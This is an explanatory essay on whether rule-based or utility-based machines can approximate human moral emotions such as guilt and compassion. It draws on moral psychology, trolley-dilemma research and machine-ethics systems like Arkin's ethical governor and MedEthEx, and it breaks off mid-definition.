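# Can rule-based or utility-based AI approximate human moral emotion?

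## What would it mean for a machine to approximate a moral emotion?

Machine ethics is a field that draws on computer science and moral philosophy to try to build artificial moral agents, which are programs or robots that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. People who use the term need not believe that such a machine has a mind. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, admitted that they disagreed about that, and set engineers the narrower task of getting machines to "act as if they were moral agents". Their opening example was the driverless train, which several airports and metro systems already ran. Such a train might one day have to steer towards either five workers or one child.

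Designers have mostly given machines meant to make moral decisions either rules to obey or a quantity of good to maximise. People also follow rules and weigh consequences, but they feel guilt, pity, anger at injustice and gratitude too, and these emotions affect what they notice and what they do next. How far either kind of machine could reproduce these emotions depends on which emotion is meant, which part of it, and how close a copy would count.

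### Haidt's four families

Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, defines a moral emotion as one linked to the interests of society, or at least of somebody other than the person who feels it. Later work such as *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* still uses this definition. Haidt identifies a moral emotion by two features: events in which the person has no stake can trigger it, as when a reader gets angry at an injustice in the newspaper, and it inclines the person to help others or uphold the social order. Both features come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between moral emotions and other emotions. For example, anger on a stranger's behalf is clearly a moral emotion, while violent rage over one's own frustrations hardly counts as one.

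He also offers a quicker test, in which the moral emotions are the difference between our emotional life and that of *Homo economicus*, an imaginary, perfectly selfish creature who cooperates only when it benefits her. She is a useful but imperfect comparison for machines that maximise a score, because a designer can make a machine's score count other people's welfare.

Haidt sorts the moral emotions into four families. The other-condemning family consists of contempt, anger and disgust, which can be moral without being kind. Haidt and a colleague showed people Hollywood film clips of injustice and had them rate alternative endings. Viewers were unsatisfied when the victim forgave and grew; they preferred the wrongdoer to suffer and to know what the suffering was for. The self-conscious family consists of shame, embarrassment and guilt, which concern one's own conduct. A man who dents a neighbour's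 car may lie awake even though nobody saw him, whereas *Homo economicus*, who cares only about his own interests, would feel no guilt.

Compassion is the only emotion in the other-suffering family. Haidt distinguishes it from distress at another's distress, which even newborns show and which a person can relieve by leaving. A nurse who sits down beside a frightened patient is showing compassion. The other-praising family contains gratitude, which inclines people to repay a benefactor, and elevation, the warm, uplifted feeling that people report when they hear of a stranger's kindness and that makes them want to be better themselves.

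Haidt calls his map a Western researcher's best guess about his own culture. He notes that most Asian cultures do not have separate words for shame and embarrassment. How much of human moral judgement these emotions drive is disputed.

### Guilt, taken apart

Guilt is a good example for working out what a machine's copy of a moral emotion would have to contain. Psychologists commonly split an emotion into components, four of which matter to a designer.

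A moral emotion begins with an appraisal, the evaluation that sets the emotion off. For guilt, this is roughly "I caused a harm I could have prevented". According to the research Haidt reviews, guilt arises overwhelmingly in close relationships, and most strongly when the harm also threatens the bond with the victim; people also feel guilty about strangers, but less often and less intensely. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* adds that guilty people tend to see the fault as something specific they could correct, such as too little effort.

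The next part is the feeling. *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank on Feelings of Shame*, a study of children, describes it as regret and remorse, along with wishing one had behaved differently and thinking over ways to undo the deed. The feeling comes with a motive to help the victim or otherwise make up for what happened. The last part is the outward expression, chiefly apology and confession. It is the only part other people see, and the easiest to fake. Haidt warns that public thanks may be no more than good manners, and the same caution surely applies to apologies.

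Guilt and shame are easy to confuse. *When style meets strategy* summarises the usual account, in which people who feel guilt condemn something they did ("I did something bad"), while people who feel shame condemn their whole self ("I am a bad person"). Ashamed people feel small and worthless and want to disappear. A robot that went quiet and avoided its user after a mistake would be closer to shame, while one that reported the mistake and helped to put it right would be closer to guilt.

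Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, think that the usual account draws the line in the wrong place. A person can feel guilty for *being* a coward, and ashamed of one isolated defect. They would have guilt concern one's responsibility for harm, and shame concern the gap between the person one is and the person one wants to be, whether or not the gap is one's own fault. They also doubt that guilt leads to repair as reliably as psychologists suppose. Guilty people deny that they meant it, play down the damage, run down the victim, or punish themselves, which helps nobody. (Haidt had found little evidence that guilt brings a desire for punishment; Miceli and Castelfranchi cite studies in which self-punishment was quite common.)

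They object partly to how guilt-proneness is measured. The questionnaire behind many of the findings counts a tendency to make amends as a sign of guilt-proneness, so it is unsurprising that guilt-prone people are found to make amends. This objection seems fair. It means that a designer who wants a machine to have guilt so that it will make amends is copying guilt at its best, which differs somewhat from guilt as people have it.

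### Two moral theories, two kinds of program

Deontological moral theories hold that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines, gives the example of a woman on the subway who steps in when teenagers harass an old man. A deontologist would say she acts rightly because there is a duty to help people in distress. Intentions matter too. If John tries to mislead Sally about the quickest way to work but tells her the truth by mistake, a Kantian will still say that he acted wrongly.

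Consequentialism is the family of theories in which an act's results make it right or wrong. In utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, the result that matters is total welfare. On this view, the woman on the subway acts rightly because the pain and humiliation she spares the old man outweigh the fun she spoils. Her motives hardly matter, and John's bungled lie did no harm. Some utilitarians apply the test to general rules rather than single acts, but Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all the consequentialist machines score single acts.

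Each theory has a natural translation into code. A rule-based design holds a list of duties and prohibitions. It takes the actions open to it, compares each with the list, strikes out those that break a rule, and picks from what remains. A utility-based design holds a way of giving each outcome a number. For every action *a* it works out which outcomes *o* might follow and how likely each one is, and then computes

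expected score of *a* = sum over all *o* of (probability of *o* given *a*) × (value of *o*)

and does whatever scores highest.

Allen and colleagues ask whether a robot on an errand should stop to help a stranger. Suppose that helping someone who needs it is worth 10 points, the delay subtracts 1, and carrying on scores 0. If a utility-based robot estimates a 50% chance that the stranger needs help, stopping scores 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so it stops. At a 5% chance, stopping scores −0.5, so it carries on. A rule-based robot with a duty to help people in distress must instead determine whether the stranger counts as a person in distress and whether the duty outranks the order to run the errand.

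Tolmeijer and colleagues list standing problems with both methods. Rules conflict or turn out to be vague, and welfare is hard to measure and harder to add up. A designer can also combine the two methods in one machine. Implementing the theories also loses part of them. For example, a program that only compares actions with a list ignores John's intention, which the Kantian thought decisive. Neither method, as it stands, includes an emotion. A designer could add a duty to apologise, or subtract points for other people's distress. The debate is about whether such additions come close to guilt or compassion.

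### Moor's four grades of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor (2009) ranks ethical agents in four levels. The lowest, an ethical impact agent, only has effects that matter morally. Moor's examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as camel riders. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information across many situations and reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can also do this, but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something) as well. Normal adult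 humans are the standard example.

Moor advised builders to aim for explicit agents because implicit ones are too limited and full ones may never exist. Rule-based and utility-based designs are both attempts to build explicit agents. His categories are not sharply defined, however. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), an earlier version of the essay, he acknowledged that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines a moral agent, which leaves it debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed it against the European Union's AI Act.

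Moor saw that a robot without empathy will sometimes miss what people need. He proposed giving it a database of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them, from which it could infer what it cannot feel. This would give the robot useful knowledge of other people's emotions, but no emotions of its own.

### A promise and a second fall

In a hypothetical case, a home-care robot looks after an elderly patient who lives alone. One evening she falls, gets up unhurt, and asks the robot not to tell her daughter, because she fears her daughter will make her leave her home. The robot promises. Some days later she falls again and injures herself. Her daughter never heard about the first fall, so she had no chance to respond to it.

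A decent human carer in the robot's place would notice that the patient is frightened when she asks for the promise, and that she fears losing her home more than she fears falling. This is moral sensitivity, the capacity to notice which features of a situation matter morally before reaching a verdict. Compassion would incline him to say yes, but he would also feel uneasy, because he can imagine how he would feel if he kept quiet and something happened to her. He might promise only that he won't ring her daughter tonight, and add that the patient must see a doctor and that he will tell the daughter if the patient falls again. Even if he promised outright, as the robot did, he would keep thinking about the risk. He would move the loose rug, listen for her at night, and bring up the daughter again when the patient was in a better mood.

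When the patient falls a second time, he mostly has to put off feeling guilty. He is alarmed and sorry for her. He looks at the injury, calls for help, and stays and talks to her until it comes. He tells the ambulance crew about the earlier fall, despite his promise, because it may affect how they treat her. He tells the patient that her daughter will have to know now, and offers to let her tell her daughter herself.

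Afterwards he feels guilty. He thinks he could have prevented her fall, but he may be wrong. She might have fallen anyway, and he was keeping his word to an adult about her own affairs. Even if he decides he was right to keep it, he still owes the daughter an account of why nobody told her. He also owes the patient an apology, and a second one if he has had to break the promise. Philosophers call what a person still owes or regrets after a justified choice between conflicting duties a moral remainder. When the daughter is angry with him, he does not treat her anger as a nuisance to manage. He is slower to promise next time. He would feel most of this even if the patient never told anyone about the promise, whereas *Homo economicus* would then feel only relief.

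Some decent carers would have refused to make the promise, and others would think they had to keep the patient's confidence even after the second fall. The emotions don't determine a single right answer, but they make some responses, such as a shrug, very hard to imagine from a decent person.

### Three standards of approximation

A robot could resemble this carer in three ways, and people who argue about artificial emotion often have different ones in mind.

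A machine behaviourally matches a moral emotion if it gives the verdicts, choices or words that a human moved by the emotion would give. In this sense, a robot matches the carer's guilt if it fetches help, admits fault to the daughter, apologises and then watches the patient more closely, even if a technician scripted all of this in advance.

For a functional match, some internal state of the machine must have the causes and effects that guilt has in a human. The robot's state must change *because* it has registered its own part in the harm, and the change must alter what it does later, including the promises it makes. One can test for this by varying the facts. The state should be weaker if no warning to the daughter could have prevented the second fall, but it should still be present if nobody else knows of the promise. A faithful copy of human guilt would also include the excuses and the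 blaming of victims that Miceli and Castelfranchi describe, so copying guilt accurately is a separate aim from making the machine behave well.

Equivalence, the most demanding standard, requires the machine to have everything that matters in the human emotion, including whatever feeling, understanding and accountability are essential to it. Whether feeling is essential is disputed. Only a full ethical agent in Moor's sense would clearly meet this standard.

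People may therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still answer the title question differently. Allen and colleagues, with their "as if", asked for a behavioural match. Moor accepted something similar, arguing that a chess program without consciousness plays well as long as it takes in the right information and processes it properly. His argument is persuasive for verdicts, such as whether to tell the daughter. It is less persuasive for the apology, because a patient may care whether anyone means it, whereas the value of a chess move doesn't depend on anyone meaning it.

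## What do emotions contribute to human moral judgement?

Philosophers have long argued over whether people reach moral verdicts by reasoning or by feeling. If guilt and compassion merely accompany verdicts reached by reasoning, a machine could judge as people do without them. If emotions help to produce the verdicts, the machine needs something that serves the same function. Since 2001, psychologists have tried to settle the question with experiments, mostly by asking people about hypothetical dilemmas involving runaway trolleys.

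### Greene's dual-process theory

In the switch dilemma, a trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both actions kill one person and save five.

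It is hard to find a principle that justifies both answers. A Kantian might say that pushing the stranger uses him as a mere means. But *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, Sommerville and colleagues, 2001) describes a variant in which the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still kill the five unless the one person's body stops it. Most people still approve of turning the trolley.

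According to Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing someone to their death triggers a fast, automatic emotional response against doing it, while a slower, more deliberate process counts the lives at stake. Flipping the switch arouses little emotion, so people decide by counting lives. In the footbridge case, the two processes conflict, and the emotional response prevails for most people. Psychologists call refusing to push the "deontological" answer and pushing the "utilitarian" one, whatever the person's reasons.

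To test the theory, Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people while each person considered 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas described "personal" harms, such as pushing the stranger or throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. Others were moral but "impersonal", such as the switch or keeping the money in a lost wallet, and the rest were not moral, such as choosing between a bus and a train. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in three areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. The researchers also timed the second group's answers to see whether emotion interfered. People who approved of a personal harm took longer than people who rejected one, as if they had to overcome a feeling. There was no such delay for the other dilemmas.

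Eighteen people is a small sample, and the brain areas in question are active in much besides emotion. The delay is even weaker evidence, because McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and traced it to a few dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected quickly. Other evidence for two processes does not depend on the delay. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) reviews experiments in which people judged dilemmas while doing a second, distracting task. The distraction slowed utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas but not answers to impersonal ones, as one would expect if the utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas take effort.

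### Patients who know the rules

A brain scan can show that emotion accompanies a moral judgement but not that it helps cause it, so researchers studied people whose social emotions had been damaged. Normal social emotion requires the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and above the eyes. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six adults with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. The patients had mostly normal intelligence, but their families and a clinician described them as having little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The study compared them with twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

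All thirty participants judged 50 scenarios. The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal ones much like everybody else. On the 21 personal ones, their odds of approving the harm were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. The patients differed only on the hard personal scenarios. On eight of the 21, nearly everyone, including every patient, gave the same answer, for example that a parent may not abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. On the remaining thirteen, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, the patients' odds of approval were about five times as high as the others'.

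Earlier studies had found that such patients still know the explicit norms of their society. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on these norms, which forbid harming people and also recommend saving as many as possible. When only the norm against harm applies, knowing it is enough to give a normal answer. When the two norms conflict, most people have a strong feeling against the harm that helps them decide, but the patients lack this feeling.

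The same kind of damage has a different effect in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Patients reject unfair offers *more* often than other people, out of what looks like anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) concludes that a simple lack of emotion cannot explain both results, and adds that nobody knows what the patients would do on a real footbridge. Koenigs and colleagues had already suggested in their 2007 paper that the damage blunts concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when provoked. That seems plausible, and it means that these patients still have emotions.

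Two further findings support a specific link between the feeling and the refusal. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, less often approved of sacrificing one person than healthy people did. Their skin responses also showed more emotional arousal, so brain damage in general does not make people more "utilitarian". According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with ventromedial damage tend to ignore intentions and judge failed attempts and accidents by their outcomes, so they might see little wrong with John's bungled lie to Sally.

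### What does "push" mean?

Someone may be willing to push a man to his death because they care a great deal about the five people on the track, or because they aren't much bothered by killing him. The patients' willingness to push therefore doesn't show that they cared more than other people about the five.

Bartels and Pizarro found in *The mismeasure of morals* (2011) that people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several tended to score higher on questionnaires for psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and the sense that life has no meaning. These traits are not usually associated with concern for humanity. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) also links this "utilitarian" answer to low empathic concern, in people who have trouble identifying their own feelings.

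Utilitarianism permits some sacrifices, but it also demands impartial concern for everyone, including distant strangers, even when helping them leaves us worse off. In four studies by Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), people who gave "utilitarian" answers to sacrificial dilemmas showed no more of this concern than others did. They identified less with humanity as a whole, gave less to charity, and were more tolerant of plain misconduct in business. The dilemmas therefore measure willingness to do harm and are a poor measure of concern for the general good.

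Refusing to push is ambiguous too. A person who refuses may be obeying a norm against killing, or may simply prefer to do nothing when unsure. Gawronski and colleagues built the CNI model in 2017 to separate these possibilities. They wrote each dilemma in four versions, so that sometimes a norm forbids acting and sometimes it requires it, and sometimes acting does more good than harm and sometimes less. From the pattern of answers the model estimates three probabilities. *C* is the chance that consequences determine the answer. If they don't, *N* is the chance that the norm does. If neither does, *I* is the chance that the person opts for inaction. In a footbridge case, where acting would break a norm but save lives, this gives

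probability of refusing = (1 − *C*) × *N* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *N*) × *I*

Suppose Ann has *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.4 and *I* = 0.5, so she refuses with probability 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49. Ben has the same *C*, but *N* = 0.1 and *I* = 0.67, so he refuses with probability 0.07 + 0.42 = 0.49. They would count as equally deontological in an ordinary trolley experiment, though Ben hardly responds to norms and mostly avoids acting.

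Gawronski and colleagues found that a distracting task made people more inclined to inaction but didn't change their sensitivity to consequences. This is a problem for Greene, who took such experiments to show that distraction interferes with counting lives. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, but no more sensitive to consequences. These estimates depend on a model that assumes norms matter only when consequences haven't already decided the answer, and people may not think that way. Still, Gawronski and colleagues are right that the original dilemmas don't separate these influences. The same problem applies to Koenigs and colleagues' patients, whose answers could reflect a weaker aversion to causing harm, weaker respect for the norm or a greater readiness to act.

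### Shooting a man with a fake gun

The aversion could be to the victim's suffering or to the act of pushing itself, whatever its outcome. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, separated the two by asking people to perform violent acts they knew were harmless. One group hit an experimenter's "shin" (a plastic pipe under a trouser leg) with a hammer, brought a rock down on a rubber hand, fired a metal replica of a handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail.

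The researchers measured how far the participants' blood vessels tightened, a bodily sign of stress. Just before the act, this rose by an average of 75 units among those about to perform the violence, compared with 34 among those about to watch it and 29 in the harmless group. The difference appeared even before the first act. If the participants were reacting to imagined suffering, watching should have been about as stressful as doing, so some of the aversion seems to be to performing the act itself.

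There are reasons for caution. The team recruited 108 people but had to drop the bodily readings of 33, and those who performed the acts reported feeling no worse than those who watched. People with stronger bodily reactions were less willing to endorse killing one to save many, but this link was clearest among those who had only watched. In a companion experiment, a strong reaction to mental arithmetic predicted a similar reluctance, so part of the link may come from a general tendency to react strongly to stress. A later paper, *At the heart of harm (2019)*, describes itself as a replication and extension of the experiment using heart measurements.

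Questionnaire results support the same conclusion. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how upset they would be by harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by harm they did not cause, such as seeing a footballer break his leg. Discomfort with the harmless acts strongly predicted refusal to sacrifice one person to save several, even when people answered the two questionnaires two years apart. Discomfort with seeing harm predicted it weakly or not at all.

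An aversion that responds to the look and feel of an act will also fail to respond to some harmful acts. Cushman and colleagues observe that someone who signs a torture order or presses the button that releases a bomb knowingly harms real people, but makes none of the movements we associate with hurting someone. A person may therefore feel very little when signing the order, even if pretending to stab an actor with a rubber knife would make them feel sick.

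### Learned aversion and planning

Why would anyone have a feeling that ignores what the act will do? Cushman's answer comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward and punishment. Such programs can work in two ways. A model-based learner builds a map of what leads to what, imagines where each course of action would end, and picks the one with the best result. A model-free learner has no map. It stores one value for each action in each kind of situation, and adjusts the value after every try:

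new value = old value + *α* × (reward received − old value)

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. Suppose that a small child has no feeling either way about pushing playmates (value 0) and that *α* is 0.5. He pushes one, she cries, and he gets a scolding, which together amount to a reward of −10. The value of pushing falls to −5, and after a second such episode to −7.5. From then on pushing is unattractive in itself. The child need not remember the episodes or predict any tears.

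The method is quick because it needs no forecast, but it is slow to adapt. Cushman illustrates this with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, a rat that has just eaten its fill still presses the lever, because value has become attached to the pressing itself rather than to the food.

He suggests that much moral aversion works in this way. Pushing people, unlike flipping switches, has usually ended badly, so the thought of pushing carries a negative value that remains even when people calculate that it would save five lives. A pretend shooting feels bad for the same reason. Few people have shot anyone, but they can acquire such values by watching others or by being told. The value may also attach to a plan. To stop a trolley with a man's body, one must aim to harm him, and plans of that kind have usually ended badly, whereas diverting a trolley requires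 only the aim of diverting it. This would explain why people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Since the stored values belong to actions, they affect judgements of omissions less, which fits the common view that poisoning someone is worse than withholding the antidote.

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) makes a similar proposal but adds a third system of inborn reflexes, which make people freeze or draw back when they expect something terrible. In Crockett's account, each system assigns a value to an action, and the brain adds up the three values. More people accept dropping the stranger through a trapdoor than pushing him, although both are equally certain to kill him. Crockett's explanation is that flipping a switch has not been linked to harm in people's past experience and calls up less vivid images of screams and gore.

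Cushman proposes that both systems in dual-process theory contain information and value, and that they differ in whether the value belongs to the act or to its outcome. This corrects Greene's contrast between emotion and reasoning, which suggests that the process behind the "utilitarian" answer is unemotional. Knowing that five is more than one does not motivate a person to act unless they also care whether the five live.

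He admits that the account covers only part of morality. Disgust at incest seems partly inborn, and people also follow rules, such as dietary laws, learned through explicit instruction. Ayars (2016) adds that people find many acts aversive without thinking them wrong, and that there was little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgements.

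There is now some evidence on the second point. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 2,328 participants. Participants made 13 choices between following a moral rule and doing what seemed to bring the most benefit, and learned the outcome after each choice. In the first experiment, when weighing costs and benefits always led to good outcomes, the share of participants who chose that way rose from 52% to 68%. When following the rule always led to good outcomes, that share fell from 56% to 44%. Many participants seemed to learn how far to trust each method in general, which is more abstract than an aversion to pushing. The change also carried over to real donations.

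If Cushman and Crockett are even partly right, emotion often produces verdicts that look like the output of a rule. A rule-based machine with "Do not push people off bridges" in its list of prohibitions would refuse to push, as most people do. The match would be behavioural but not functional, because people learn their aversion through tears and scoldings, whereas a programmer gives the machine its rule. The difference would show in new situations. A learned aversion varies in strength, extends to similar acts, and changes with experience. A written rule does none of this unless somebody adds it.

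### Blair and the psychopaths

In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair proposed that most people find the sight of someone crying or terrified unpleasant, and so come to dislike the acts that cause it, such as hitting. Someone who is not upset by other people's distress would never acquire this aversion, and Blair thought this was what goes wrong in psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, impulsiveness and lack of guilt. Cushman's review cites evidence that psychopaths respond less to distress and are poor at learning to avoid acts that turn out badly, even when the acts have nothing to do with morality. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, report Blair's later view that the main fault lies in the amygdala, a deep brain structure crucial for this kind of learning.

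Blair's best-known evidence came from a test of whether people distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. Young children say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because of the rule. Blair gave the test to offenders in British secure hospitals. The non-psychopaths drew the distinction, but the psychopaths largely failed to and seldom mentioned the victim's welfare. Surprisingly, the psychopaths treated conventional wrongs as moral ones, which Blair suspected was because they wanted to look reformed.

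Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl repeated the test in 2012 with 109 prisoners and a forced choice between the two kinds of wrong, so that nobody could gain by condemning everything. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. This casts doubt on the claim that psychopaths cannot tell moral wrongs from other wrongs. Many may know the difference and not care. Psychopaths are also a poor test of what happens when moral emotion alone is missing because, as Railton (2020) points out in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, they have serious trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others.

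### Six jobs that emotion does

A machine would have to do at least six things to reproduce what moral emotions do for people. The evidence that people need emotion to do them is stronger for some than for others.

- Noticing: people react to bodily force, and to the use of a person as a means, before they can explain why these matter. The home carer sees that his patient is frightened. Railton argues that an artificial system might learn to detect such features reliably without feeling anything.
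- Weighing: when norms conflict, a feeling often helps to decide between them. Koenigs and colleagues' patients are the best evidence for this, though there were only six of them.
- Motivating: a person can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Emotion gives the knowledge some force, and this holds for concern about outcomes as much as for aversion to acts.
- Learning from error: another person's distress, or one's own guilt, makes a harmful act less attractive next time. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020) suggests that people turn the avoidance of harm into a habit especially readily, because it matters so much to social life.
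- Repairing: guilt inclines people to apologise and make amends, if less dependably than psychologists once thought. Trolley experiments have nothing to offer here, since they stop at the verdict and never ask what the bystander owes the dead man's family. Railton holds that guilt and forgiveness greatly enrich a life governed by shared norms, but that agents able to regulate themselves and keep agreements could live such a life without them.
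- Signalling: visible emotion shows others what to expect. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found in 2016 that people put more trust in a partner who refused to sacrifice one person for several than in one who was willing to. A carer who is plainly upset by his patient's fall gives her daughter some reason to believe that he will be more careful.

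## How much of moral emotion can rules reproduce?

A rule can imitate an aversion. For example, a machine with a rule against pushing people off bridges will not push anyone. Beyond single bans, some designers have built filters that block forbidden actions, others have taught programs to decide between conflicting duties, and a few logicians have defined guilt and regret so that a program can work out when it meets the conditions for them.

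### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the ethical governor, a filter for armed military robots named after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes it as a component added between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out.

The governor holds a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement (a force's own instructions on when to fire). It also holds a list of obligations, which come from the rules of engagement alone. When the robot proposes to fire at a target that it has identified with enough certainty, the governor works through these steps:

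1. It checks every prohibition, and blocks the shot if even one applies.
2. It checks the obligations, and blocks the shot unless at least one requires it.
3. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for the combination most likely to disable the target with the least harm to bystanders. If no combination keeps the harm in proportion to the target's military importance, it blocks the shot.

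When a prohibition blocks a shot, the governor reports the reason to the robot's planning software and to the human commander. The last step compares outcomes, as a utility-based machine would, but only for shots the rules already permit.

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The control software proposes to attack them. The governor's rules prohibit strikes near cultural landmarks, including cemeteries, so it blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander.

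The robot has no model of compassion, which Arkin and colleagues admit some people will consider a serious deficit on a battlefield. They argue that the laws of war already contain considerable compassion, so a robot that strictly obeys them shows compassion for civilians, the wounded and other noncombatants. For example, if an enemy soldier surrenders, the governor holds fire and sends a request to friendly forces to take him prisoner.

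This view has some merit. A soldier who spares the wounded only because he fears a court martial still spares them, and so does the robot. But the funeral example shows that the match is limited. A human pilot might hold back because the people below are burying a friend, whereas the governor blocks the attack because of where they are standing. If they had held the funeral in an open field, the landmark rule would not have applied, but the pilot would have had the same reason to hold back. Compassion also moves people to help, while most of the governor's rules only prohibit harm.

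Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, reports two objections that Matthias made to the governor in 2011. Some of its rules are too vague to apply mechanically. In Kosovo, for instance, soldiers could use "minimum force" against someone about to endanger life if nothing else would prevent it, which requires them to judge what the person intends. The governor also has no way to question its own rules. A soldier's pity or disgust may lead him to refuse an order that no rule forbids, but the governor has no basis for such a refusal. (Arkin's team has also given the robot a number that stands for guilt, which makes it a combined design.)

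### Duties learned from cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a machine that could handle conflicting duties. They started from the theory of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several *prima facie* duties, which bind us unless a stronger duty overrides them. He listed seven: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. A machine that followed this list would make amends and return favours, much as guilt and gratitude incline people to do.

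Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts between the duties. The Andersons thought that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they looked for a procedure instead. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents MedEthEx, a program that advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user scores each action on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

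In one of the program's training cases, a patient will probably die of an infection without an antibiotic, but he refuses it because his religion has long forbidden him to take medicine. If he instead refused because of a false rumour that the drug was unsafe, his decision would not be fully autonomous, and accepting it would satisfy the duty to respect autonomy less well.

| Action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
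|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the religious refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Accept the refusal based on a rumour | −2 | −2 | +1 |

MedEthEx learned how to compare such scores from four cases on which its designers took ethicists to agree. It used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general rules that fit every correct example and no incorrect one. "Accepting is better than trying again" was a correct example for the religious patient, and the same statement with the actions swapped was an incorrect one. The program ended up with four rules, any one of which is enough to make action A preferable to action B. Two of them matter here:

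- A is at least 3 points ahead on autonomy.
- A is at least 1 point ahead on avoiding harm, and at most 2 points behind on autonomy.

For the religious patient, accepting the decision is 3 points ahead on autonomy, so the doctor should accept it. For the patient who believed the rumour, trying again is 2 points behind on autonomy but 4 ahead on avoiding harm, so the doctor should try again. The program learned that a doctor should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great improvement in his life.

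Only 18 combinations of scores are possible in this dilemma, and Anderson and colleagues report that the four training cases yielded a principle that covers the other 14. But the person who enters the scores has already made much of the moral judgment. In another training case, a man with a large, harmless growth on his face refuses safe surgery. People have rejected him for years, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor believes that he is depressed, so accepting his decision scores +1 for autonomy. If she had taken his calm at face value and entered +2, the program would have recommended accepting his decision. The program can weigh the duties, but it relies on a person to notice the depression.

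Others have built on this work. Sharkey describes a version on a small Nao robot that decides whether to remind a patient to take medicine, and whether to report a patient who won't. *METHAD*, a later medical adviser, uses the four principles of medical ethics from which MedEthEx drew its three duties, but represents them in a network of causally linked factors instead of logical rules.

### Guilt as a formula

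Neither Arkin's governor nor MedEthEx represents an emotion in its rules. Some logicians have tried to do so, often starting from Ortony, Clore and Collins's 1988 theory, in which each type of emotion has its own appraisal. Remorse, for example, combines disapproval of one's own blameworthy action with displeasure at its results. These appraisals concern beliefs, desires and standards, so a logic with symbols for all three can express them. Adam, Herzig and Longin translated the theory into such a logic in 2009.

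Lorini and Schwarzentruber gave a definition of regret in 2011. Roughly, I regret an outcome if I wanted it not to happen and know that I could have prevented it. "Could have prevented" has an exact meaning here: the outcome happened, and what everybody else did was not enough to guarantee it whatever I did. If we replace the wish with a norm, we get a rule for guilt. I am guilty about a harm *h* if

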